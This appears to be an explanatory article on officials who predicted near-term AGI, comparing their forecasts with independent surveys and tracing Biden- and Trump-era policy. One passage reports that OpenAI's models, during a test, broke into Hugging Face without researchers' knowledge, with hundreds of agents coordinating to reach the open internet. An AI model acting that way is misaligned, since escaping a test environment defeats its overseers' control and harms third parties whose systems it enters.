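# Government officials who say AGI is a few years away: what they said, why they believed it and what they did

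## What AGI means and what counts as an official expecting it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as a capable person. Researchers disagree about how near AGI is and what test would show that it had arrived. Since 2024, senior officials and politicians in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Asia have said in public that AGI or something better could arrive within a few years, often within a single term of office. Some gave their own date, some repeated one they had heard, and some used the term without committing to a forecast.

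### The terms

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could do a firm's bookkeeping one week and its contract negotiations the next, each roughly as well as a competent employee, though nobody had built it for either job. Definitions vary, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight targets that forecasters use. One requires AI to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Another requires it to match the best professionals at virtually every mental task. A third compares AI with a well-educated adult across the range of mental abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored 57 per cent on that scale and had serious gaps, including in long-term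 memory.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. An AGI could do a job in a drug laboratory, while a superintelligence could design medicines that no laboratory's staff would ever have found and argue for their patents better than the best lawyers. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. In American documents, the capitalized term "Super Intelligence" can mean any AI, however capable, because it has been the US government's official name for all artificial intelligence since September 2026.

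Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The term covers any AI whose impact on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, and forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. A system that could only do scientific research would qualify if its discoveries raised an economy's growth from 2 per cent a year to 20.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. A model would design its successor, write the code, run the experiments and do the training, and the successor would then do the same, faster. Current models already help with parts of this work, but Sarma and colleagues set the threshold at automating all or nearly all of it. Of the four terms, this one worries specialists most directly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence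 Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

### Five questions and one sentence

Comparing officials' statements requires knowing five things about each one: who the speaker was and what office they held, exactly what they predicted, when they expected it, whose authority they relied on, and how they hedged. A much-quoted sentence from the US Senate shows why all five are necessary.

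The speaker was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. On 17 September 2024 he chaired *Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives*, a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. As subcommittee chair, he could summon witnesses and draft bills, but he could not direct an agency or spend money. He and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already written a draft that would have required licences for companies doing high-risk AI development.

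He spoke of AI "smarter or at least as smart as human beings" but offered no test for it. He said AGI might come "in 10 or 20 years" and then, a sentence or two later, that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". Counted from the day of the hearing, the first range runs from 2034 to 2044 and the second from September 2025 to September 2027. Quoting only the second range makes him sound a good deal more certain than he was.

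Blumenthal was reporting what somebody else had told the Senate, and this affects how to read his remark more than any other point. An essay in TIME the following month ended the quotation at the word "prediction", but the fuller transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Transcript*, continues with "in fact, before this committee".

That somebody was probably Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, who testified minutes later. Blumenthal referred to the witnesses' testimony before any of them had spoken, so he or his staff had evidently read the written versions. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) gives the same two ranges in the same order. She wrote that many scientists and engineers at the AI companies thought AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years, "and some in as little as 1-3 years". She did not adopt either figure. She said she did not know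 how long there was to prepare, and under questioning she told Hawley that OpenAI's most aggressive predictions might well be wrong. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher on the same panel, gave his own view, but said only that he found it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years.

So the forecast came from unnamed company employees. Toner, who doubted it, attributed it to "some" of them, and a senator then repeated it publicly as "the latest prediction", as though the field had revised its estimate. Hawley praised the witnesses that afternoon for lacking the financial interest of the executives who had testified previously. That was fair to the witnesses, but the forecast was still not independent, because the people Toner was describing worked for the companies.

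Blumenthal hedged the longer range with "might" and the shorter one only by attributing it to others. But he also called the arrival date "the 64 billion dollar question", according to TIME, which suggests he didn't think he knew the answer.

### Expecting it, insuring against it, using the word

An official expects AGI if he or she says that it will probably come, and roughly when. If the date passes without it, the official was wrong. Many people in government hold a weaker view. They think AGI may well not come soon but would matter so much that the state should prepare for it, so a missed date doesn't prove them wrong. Toner argued in 2024 that even if the shortest estimates failed, human-level AI within a decade or two was a real enough possibility to justify preparing now. Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same to the US government. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan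 without first agreeing on how likely one is, and the RAND review recommends that they treat AGI similarly.

Officials also sometimes use the word for effect. A minister who wants to make a speech sound urgent, or a country look attractive to investors, can mention AGI and mean only "very advanced AI". The usual sign is that removing the word would change nothing, because no date or decision depends on it.

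Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, make a related distinction among experts. Some hold that AI will inevitably transform society, others that it very likely will, and a mixed group of sceptics doubts it. Fisher and Severini argue that these camps disagree about how to read the history of technology at least as much as about technical facts, and that political leaders have often deferred to AI experts as if the matter were purely technical. Their example is António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. In 2023, less than two weeks after a group of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, he cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" in calling for global action, without mentioning how divided those experts were. Toner's qualifier "some" was overlooked in the same way, on a smaller scale.

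It is unclear whether Blumenthal himself expected AGI soon. He said there was "no time to lose", which sounds as if he did. But he had just spent several minutes on faked images of schoolchildren and cloned voices used in fraud, and his proposals included watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harms and an independent oversight body. Those proposals would have made sense to him even if AGI were fifty years away. At most, the record suggests he wanted insurance in case AGI came soon and used some rhetoric to argue for it.

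### Where independent forecasts stand

An official's predicted date for AGI means little without other forecasts to compare it with. Officials hear the AI companies' forecasts most, and these tend to predict that AGI will arrive soon. Several organizations outside the companies also collect estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Metaculus is a website that pools predictions, which anyone can submit. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises the latest round, which came out in September 2026.

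| Forecast | What has to happen | When asked | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition |
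| Metaculus, as given by Sarma and colleagues | AI meets the site's own checkable criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
| AI Impacts, as given by Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| The same survey, asked differently | Machines can take over every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from the different definitions in the middle column. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercial product that outperforms top-tenth professionals in every field, and the institute asks when most of the panel will agree that this has happened. Metaculus needs a question that somebody can settle, so it uses a narrower target, and narrower targets are met sooner. The institute's date is also conditional, though people who quote it often leave that out. Its median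 expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would come before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplied together, these give about a one in five chance by 2039.

Forecasters also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into ordinary use, and when it affects wages or productivity. American factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity. So a computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

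Differences in definition do not fully explain why forecasts differ. The AI Impacts respondents put the automation of every occupation 56 years later than machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, although the two sound almost the same. The researchers who ran the survey are not sure why. So wide a gap within one group suggests that many respondents have no settled forecast and are reacting to the wording. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the researchers think that staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably under-represented. In interviews, Field and colleagues found university researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, which suggests that having too few company staff in the survey made its dates later.

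Nearly all these estimates have moved earlier. The Metaculus figure stood at about 2070 in 2020, and the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, gave 2061 where the latest gives 2042. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a comparison of five groups of forecasters from March 2025, found the same shift in every group and judged none of them especially reliable. Its author, Benjamin Todd, later checked how forecasts had fared over 18 months of actual progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters were among the furthest behind, that AI experts were also too slow, and that company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd had himself argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result suits him, though he marks his own numbers as too slow as well. His scores also concern progress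 over months. Nobody has yet had a forecast of AGI itself come due under an agreed definition, and Sarma and colleagues count this among the field's main weaknesses. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, with its human authors directing the work and checking the citations.)

In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of researchers, 22 per cent said that AGI already exists, while 52 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll is weak evidence because only 103 people answered it online, but it does show how widely people who publish in the field can disagree.

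An official who says "within a few years" therefore expects AGI before every central date in the table. That forecast is still within the range of serious opinion, and recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress.

### The incidents of 2026

By the second half of 2026 officials could cite events as well as forecasts. One was the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that officials mention mainly for its skill at attacking computer systems. METR, an independent research group, measures ability more generally. It times how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then checks which of those tasks a model can finish. In May METR found that Mythos Preview succeeded four times out of five on tasks that take people about three hours. Experts surveyed that spring by the Forecasting Research Institute had expected the best model to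 reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

The most widely known event was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own over many steps, had coordinated to get access to the open internet. Other developers soon reported similar incidents.

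The developers then began to talk about slowing down, and to some extent did. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to a slower pace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a call for a slower pace and for outside evaluators to examine the models. OpenAI had meanwhile released a new model, Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might be the start of the AGI era.

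These events are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than they seem. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could become dangerous in hacking or biology before it meets any definition of general intelligence. The Hugging Face attack gives an official good reason to worry about systems that already exist. But to conclude that AGI will arrive by 2028, for example, the official also needs someone else's forecast.

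## The Biden White House, 2024 to early 2025

President Joe Biden's advisers reasoned from trends in computing, since they had no cases of escaped AI agents to cite. Neither their main document on AI and national security nor the speech that launched it used the term AGI. The clearest forecast from anyone in that White House came from Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI. In March 2025, six weeks after leaving government, he said that something like AGI would quite likely arrive while Donald Trump was president.

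### A decision about chips, before ChatGPT

On 9 December 2024, while he still had the job, Buchanan explained at a public event how the thinking began. The transcript is *International AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By 2022, he and a few colleagues, including Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire, had concluded that AI would matter a great deal in the competition with China and that it depended heavily on computing power. The United States and its partners in Asia and Europe were very strong in making advanced chips, so the group argued for refusing to sell the best ones to China. Biden and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed. The administration issued the controls on 7 October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

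It is less clear how capable the group expected AI to become. In an interview for CSIS, Gregory Allen asked Buchanan whether he had foreseen in 2022 that models would grow larger and more general. Buchanan said he had believed in the importance of AI and computing power since before he joined the government, but he left his colleagues to say what they had been thinking. The introduction to a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI*, credits the team with moving "before the rest of the world grasped what was coming". That judgement was made in hindsight, and Buchanan made no such claim for his colleagues in 2024.

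Over the next two years the White House paid more attention to the models themselves. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a separate memorandum on national security, which officials spent about a year preparing. They briefed reporters on the eve of its publication. In the White House's record of that briefing, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official stated the administration's premise that frontier AI was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT.

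### What the memorandum assumes

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. Only one paragraph discusses the pace of progress. It says that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, then lists four factors that had been driving AI forward: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to spend, and larger training datasets. These "show little sign of abating", so AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

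This forecast is cautious. It gives no date and no level of ability that AI is supposed to reach, and "may" leaves room for progress to stop. The document defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", so the threshold rises as the technology improves, and officials never had to decide what would count as human-level. The unclassified text does not use the term AGI. A classified annex deals mainly with threats from adversaries.

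Biden came close to the subject of AGI when he told the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, to check new models for several dangerous abilities. Most were familiar, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the list also included acting maliciously without human direction, and automating the development of other models with the same dangerous abilities, which is a narrow form of recursive self-improvement. So the people who drafted the list thought this was possible enough to test for in 2025, though not necessarily likely.

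At the CSIS event Allen praised the memorandum for "wrestling openly" with things like AGI, although the word isn't in it. Buchanan talked instead about general-purpose systems, "without getting into the AGI discussion", and added a little later that such systems had tremendous value even if they were not general intelligence. He probably had a practical reason for avoiding the word. The memorandum's readers were defence and intelligence agencies, and Buchanan said that Pentagon staff, if asked about AI, would have answered quite correctly that they had been doing it for decades. He wanted them to see that general-purpose models were a different kind of tool and to start buying them, and an argument about when machines would match people would not have helped.

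### Sullivan and Biden

Sullivan launched the memorandum in a speech at the National War College on the day Biden signed it. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), he said the scientists, company heads, engineers and campaigners he had spoken with over four years had a spectrum of expectations. At one end were experts who thought AI would keep growing exponentially and building on itself, perhaps very fast, "well within this decade". At the other were people who thought progress had levelled off or soon would, and that the important work was putting existing systems to use.

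Sullivan did not say which group he believed. He said his job was to have the government ready for "every scenario along the spectrum", and he named 2025, 2027 and 2030 as years to prepare for. His case for preparing therefore didn't depend on which group was right. He also reported expert opinion more carefully than Senator Blumenthal had five weeks earlier, describing the doubters at the same length as the enthusiasts.

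He was much less guarded about speed. He told the officers that an AI application could look fundamentally different in six weeks, let alone six months. His main example was protein folding, or working out a protein's three-dimensional shape. By 2018 scientists had found the structures of around 150,000 proteins, some after years of work. By 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind had released predictions for hundreds of millions. DeepMind built that system for one scientific problem, so the example showed how quickly AI could transform a field, but it was much weaker evidence that a single system would soon be able to do most kinds of mental work.

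Biden's own view is unclear. Buchanan said that the president had probably put it best, at least for a foreign audience, in his last address to the UN General Assembly, in September 2024. Sullivan said he agreed with a line Biden often used, that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty. The line covers all technology, and there is no agreed measure of technological change, so it can't be checked as a forecast of AGI. At most it shows that Biden expected the coming decade to be unusual.

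In January 2025, at the second-to-last White House press briefing of Biden's term, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat to national security that Trump would inherit. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*, Sullivan replied that he could have said China or Russia, but he chose "the scale, pace, and breathtaking speed with which AI is going to transform" the world. He said AI would work either for the United States or against it, and that the country had to stay ahead and shape the rules. This time he did not mention the people who expected a plateau, though he was giving a spoken answer to a single question and had little room to do so. He still gave no date and did not mention AGI.

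### Buchanan's forecast

Buchanan went further after the administration ended. He telephoned Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, and appeared on Klein's podcast on 4 March 2025. Klein (2025) began the episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, by saying that one person after another, from AI companies and from government, had come to him to say that they used to expect AGI in five to fifteen years and now expected it in two or three. Klein believed them. He had invited Buchanan partly because no AI company was paying Buchanan.

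Buchanan said he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems". He didn't love the term AGI, but he thought it would fit within the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. When Klein asked what such systems could do, Buchanan gave the standard definition of AGI, a system that can do almost any mental task a human can, but added, "I don't know that we'll quite see that in the next four years". He did expect "something like that", a system with remarkable breadth that in some cases exceeded human ability, more or less regardless of the field. Klein suggested systems that could replace people in mentally demanding jobs, and Buchanan agreed, adding "or key parts" of those jobs.

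The two halves of this answer don't fit together well. Buchanan was unsure that AGI, as he defined it, would arrive during Trump's term. He expected something a good deal weaker and much harder to check. An AI that drafts contracts and summarises case law already does key parts of a lawyer's job, but one that could do nearly everything a lawyer does, and then the work of an accountant or an engineer, would be far more capable. If either existed in January 2029, he could reasonably claim to have been right.

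Others then stated Buchanan's forecast more firmly than he had. In his title, Klein described it as something "the government" knew, though it was one man's expectation, supported by people Klein did not name. The administration Buchanan served had left office, and its memorandum had not committed it to such a forecast. Ten days after the podcast, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that Buchanan believed transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, which changed both what was predicted and the deadline. Blumenthal's "latest prediction" had reached the Senate through similar retelling.

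Buchanan based his view on "trend lines that looked very clear" from inside the White House, but he did not name them when he made the claim. He probably meant the drivers listed in the memorandum. The ChinaTalk introduction also mentions scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data. Klein said that OpenAI's new Deep Research tool had taken minutes to produce a report on constitutional history as good as the middling work his research teams turned out in days. He added that people at software firms had told him machines would write most code within a year or two. Buchanan said that "today is the worst it's ever going to be" and agreed that anyone who didn't use the systems would underrate them.

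Such trends are evidence that AI will improve, but they don't show when it will become AGI, because nobody knows how much improvement that requires. Buchanan was also less independent than Klein implied. He drew no company salary and had written about computing power as a university professor, well before joining the White House. But private companies were producing most of the results behind the trends that officials followed. Buchanan himself said on the podcast that the military had paid for nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the early internet, but that AI was the first revolutionary technology it had not funded, so the government lacked the understanding it used to have.

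### What the administration did, and why

The October 2022 controls restricted the sale to China of chips used to train advanced AI and of the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make such equipment, later joined in. The official justification was that China's armed forces were using American chips to modernise, including in their nuclear weapons programme. Allen said that procurement records proved this. He also pointed out that officials have to write down a reason that satisfies the law, but not every reason they have. Buchanan would not speculate about other reasons. He said the military facts were indisputable and "that's kind of all you need". In September 2022 Sullivan had given a broader aim, to keep as large a lead as possible in computing, biology and clean energy.

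The administration tightened its export controls again on 2 December 2024, adding high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Buchanan had not worked on that rule, but he explained that this memory had become vital for training large systems. By then newspapers were reporting large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China. Allen said that unlimited smuggling would make the controls useless, and Buchanan agreed that weak enforcement would undermine the whole policy.

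Controls aimed at China left open the question of chip sales to other countries. If a company in the Gulf could buy tens of thousands of chips, a Chinese firm might end up using them. In his October speech Sullivan previewed a worldwide system, which the administration issued as a rule in January 2025. It would cover exports of the most advanced chips, broad access to less advanced computing for uses such as health and farming, partnerships between American firms and foreign countries, and security standards for those partnerships. His reasons were that companies about to invest hundreds of billions of dollars needed to know the rules, and that countries without access to American technology might turn to China's. Buchanan said in December that the government wanted to know where chips were going, who was using them and probably how many there were, above all to keep them out of Chinese military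 data centres.

The last big measure concerned electricity. Buchanan said that American demand for power had been roughly flat for 25 years and that AI needed a lot of it. In September 2024 the White House brought together the heads of AI firms, chipmakers, data-centre builders and utilities to discuss what was holding up construction. In the memorandum, the president then told his chief of staff to speed up permits. An order on AI infrastructure followed in January 2025. Sullivan had warned that the country would risk falling behind without "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of new clean power within a few years. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Buchanan argued partly from the precedent of chip manufacturing, which the United States had let go overseas and regretted. Building on Sullivan's scale would make little sense if AI was about to stop improving, so this measure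 depended more than the others on the expectation of rapid progress. Even so, Buchanan said that electric cars and new factories would need much of the same power.

The memorandum also gave agencies dozens of tasks. The table shows some of them, with deadlines counted from 24 October 2024.

| Task | Days allowed | Date due |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence officials set up a group on buying AI | 30 | 23 November 2024 |
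| Chief AI officers of the main agencies form a coordination group | 45 | 8 December 2024 |
| White House and intelligence staff review whether spying on American AI firms is a high enough priority | 90 | 22 January 2025 |
| The National Security Agency develops rapid classified tests of AI's ability to aid cyberattacks | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| The AI Safety Institute tests at least two frontier models before release | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
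| The AI Safety Institute reports its findings to the president | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| White House science staff and others issue guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | 540 | 17 April 2026 |

The stated purpose was to adopt AI faster than China while keeping its use within legal and ethical limits. Among other things, a companion document barred agencies from removing humans from decisions that lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Officials argued that such limits would speed up adoption, because staff who don't know what they are allowed to do tend to do nothing. Sullivan and Buchanan both compared this to the railways, where trains ran faster once there were safety standards.

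Biden left office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after signing. Only the first two deadlines in the table fell within his term, so whoever won the election, held twelve days after the signing, would have to carry out most of the programme.

### Too little, or too much

Late in the interview, Klein said he found the conversation frustrating. People told him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but gave vague answers when he asked what to do about it. The Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back, and nearly everything it had asked of companies was voluntary. Investors such as Marc Andreessen had still attacked it fiercely, and Klein wondered whether the two sides disagreed about anything beyond tone. Apart from chip controls, he could not see a policy that matched the scale of the claim.

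Buchanan replied that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He said somebody could conclude from the lines on a graph that AGI was coming soon without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He considered chip controls a special case because they would be useful under almost any circumstances and provided more time. He said the administration had never expected AGI to arrive during its term, so its other work was to create bodies such as the AI Safety Institute that a later team could use, and it left that team to decide how much to regulate.

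This is a fair defence of the chip controls, but a weaker one of the administration's other measures, given Buchanan's own dates. If AGI is two to four years away, waiting until July 2025 for a testing body's first report to the president uses up a good part of the time available. The measures were also easy to undo. The institute had no power to compel anyone, and by December 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it examine their models before release. When a reporter on the October briefing call asked about making companies' safety promises binding, the White House official said that work with Congress was ongoing and that the memorandum dealt with the government's own commitments.

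The administration may have had no better idea. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Lee (2025) observed that many people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously and asked what that would mean in practice. This was much the same question Klein had asked, put to a wider group. Lee's title is slightly too strong, since Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted a licensing law for high-risk AI before either of them raised it. Washington lacked agreement that AGI was near enough to justify such a law, and a memorandum that avoided the word was unlikely to create that agreement.

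The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that the government had done too much because of a bad forecast. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. He wrote that language models still invented facts, reasoned erratically and failed to multiply long numbers reliably. He had listed the underlying problems in a 2001 book, and he expected researchers to solve them one at a time over many years. He also thought that AI companies, which needed the prospect of AGI to justify their valuations, had persuaded officials without technical training that it was closer than it was. In his view, chip controls and huge data centres rested "almost entirely" on that belief. If language models turned out to be the wrong route, the country would have wasted a lot of money on them and neglected other research.

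Marcus was right that the podcast spent almost no time on the case against AGI arriving soon. His technical evidence looks weaker now, because it came from early-2025 models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and Todd's later check of forecasts found that most people had expected too little progress from then on. He was wrong about the chip controls, or at least their stated basis, because the administration had made the military case for them before ChatGPT existed, and that case did not require AGI. He made a stronger argument when he questioned what a lead would be worth. Buchanan had spoken of "profound economic and military" advantages for the country that reached AGI first, but his examples were better hacking and faster analysis of satellite pictures. Marcus doubted that a six-month lead would last, since competitors had recently been copying each advance almost immediately.

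Buchanan's reply to Klein depended on the next administration wanting what he had left for it, and in December he had been hopeful that it would. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order, but Buchanan attributed that to politics. He expected "far more continuity than not" once the new officials looked at the details on chips, power, security and China.

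## The Trump administration in 2025: from DeepSeek to GPT-5

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed his own, which gave White House officials 180 days to write an AI action plan, Quartz reported. The new team also faced Buchanan's question of how capable AI was about to become, and its members disagreed about the answer. The vice president read a well-known scenario about runaway AI and said parts of it worried him, while the president's main adviser on AI called AGI overhyped. Much of what they said was in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January and OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August.

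### What DeepSeek's models showed

The famous claim that DeepSeek trained a leading model for less than $6 million comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in which the company's engineers described V3, an ordinary language model released that December. The final training took 2.788 million hours of chip time. The engineers assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. In their own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of 2024. Reporters soon attached the figure to R1, as Meyer (2025) did in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*.

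R1 was V3 with a second stage of training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the engineers gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, had it make 16 attempts at each, and rewarded those that reached the right answer in the right format, without showing it how to reason. Its score on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, well above the average human entrant. Its answers also grew longer, because it had started checking its work and trying other approaches. This first version mixed English with Chinese and was weak at general writing, so the engineers added further training to make R1's answers more readable and useful.

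On Monday 27 January American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by about 17 per cent. Investors feared that if a small Chinese company could do this for $6 million, the billions that American companies were spending might be wasted.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that he thought they had misread the cost. He estimated that the price of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold every year. The American models that V3 resembled were up to a year old, so a new model of the same quality should have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Anthropic had spent only a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei ran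 a competitor and was campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports, so he had reasons to play DeepSeek down. But he accepted the company's cost figure, so his argument does not depend on DeepSeek having understated it.

He did think it was new for a Chinese company, DeepSeek, to be the one demonstrating the expected fall in cost. He put V3 seven to ten months behind the American models, and he thought R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September. He expected R1's match with o1 to be temporary. The second kind of training was so new that a small budget still bought large gains, so several companies could stay level until budgets grew.

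### A closer race, or a nearer AGI

An official could have concluded from all this that China was closer behind than Washington had assumed. The evidence for that was good, although DeepSeek was not short of chips. It reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, some of them bought before the United States banned their sale to China. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that export controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent and might need another year or two to have a substantial effect.

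An official could also have concluded that AGI was nearer. A simple method had taken a model from poor to excellent at competition mathematics, and companies had barely begun to spend money on it, so there was reason to expect fast progress in 2025. But the method depends on answers that a computer can check, and it was unclear how far the gains would spread to tasks that usually lack them, such as negotiating a contract or diagnosing a failing business. Amodei kept his forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, because he had already expected costs to fall at this rate.

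Trump and his advisers talked only about the race. The president told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries". According to The Hill's *Trump*, he added that it could be a positive development, because companies might not need to spend "billions and billions". Amodei held almost the opposite view, that companies put every saving into training a smarter model and end up spending more. Only days earlier, Trump had announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion data-centre programme.

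David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, said R1 showed that the race would be very competitive. He also said it proved Trump right to cancel Biden's order, which in his view had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same. The second claim was weak because, as Meyer pointed out, China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its own AI companies, and DeepSeek had made its progress under them.

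### Vance and the pause

Vice President JD Vance distrusted the AI companies' warnings before he took office. In remarks at a July 2024 Senate hearing, quoted by the ChinaTalk editor Nicholas Welch, he worried that rules written at the urging of the biggest companies would mainly protect those companies. In February 2025 he told an international AI summit in Paris that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

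Three months later Vance sounded less certain. Ross Douthat of the New York Times interviewed him at the American embassy in Rome, mostly about immigration. *AI #117*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces the passages on AI at length. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", which Mowshowitz identifies as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people.

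Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Mowshowitz took this as a hint that Vance would accept a pause if China joined in, which Vance may have meant but did not say.

This answer is hard to reconcile with what he had said about jobs a few minutes earlier, when he expected "a relatively slow pace of change". He argued that banks employ more tellers now than when cash machines arrived, and that self-driving technology might let lorry drivers sleep more and earn more. A technology that does no more than that could not enslave a country. He also feared that people might soon wake up in a world without cybersecurity, and that teenagers would prefer chatbots to each other. He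 gave no date for AGI and did not use the term in these passages. He seems to have thought that something very powerful was possible, without having a settled view of how likely it was.

### GPT-5 and the "Goldilocks" post

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many reviewers were disappointed. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Gary Marcus, who called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Newport argued that the big improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 had come from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and he asked whether AI might not get much better for a while.

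Two days after the release, on a Saturday, Sacks published a long post on X. The text is in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), an approving post on an economics blog. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote. As he described them, they had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave all others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He gave three pieces of evidence against it:

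- The leading models scored about the same on standard tests.
- Companies kept overtaking one another with each release.
- Models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics.

He called the situation "Goldilocks", with five big American companies competing strongly and none holding a monopoly. People still had to set AI's goals, feed it context and check its work, so he thought predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". But he wrote that the race was very dynamic, so the situation could change, and he praised the companies' progress. Fortune (2025) placed him between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the far more worried Amodei.

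Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

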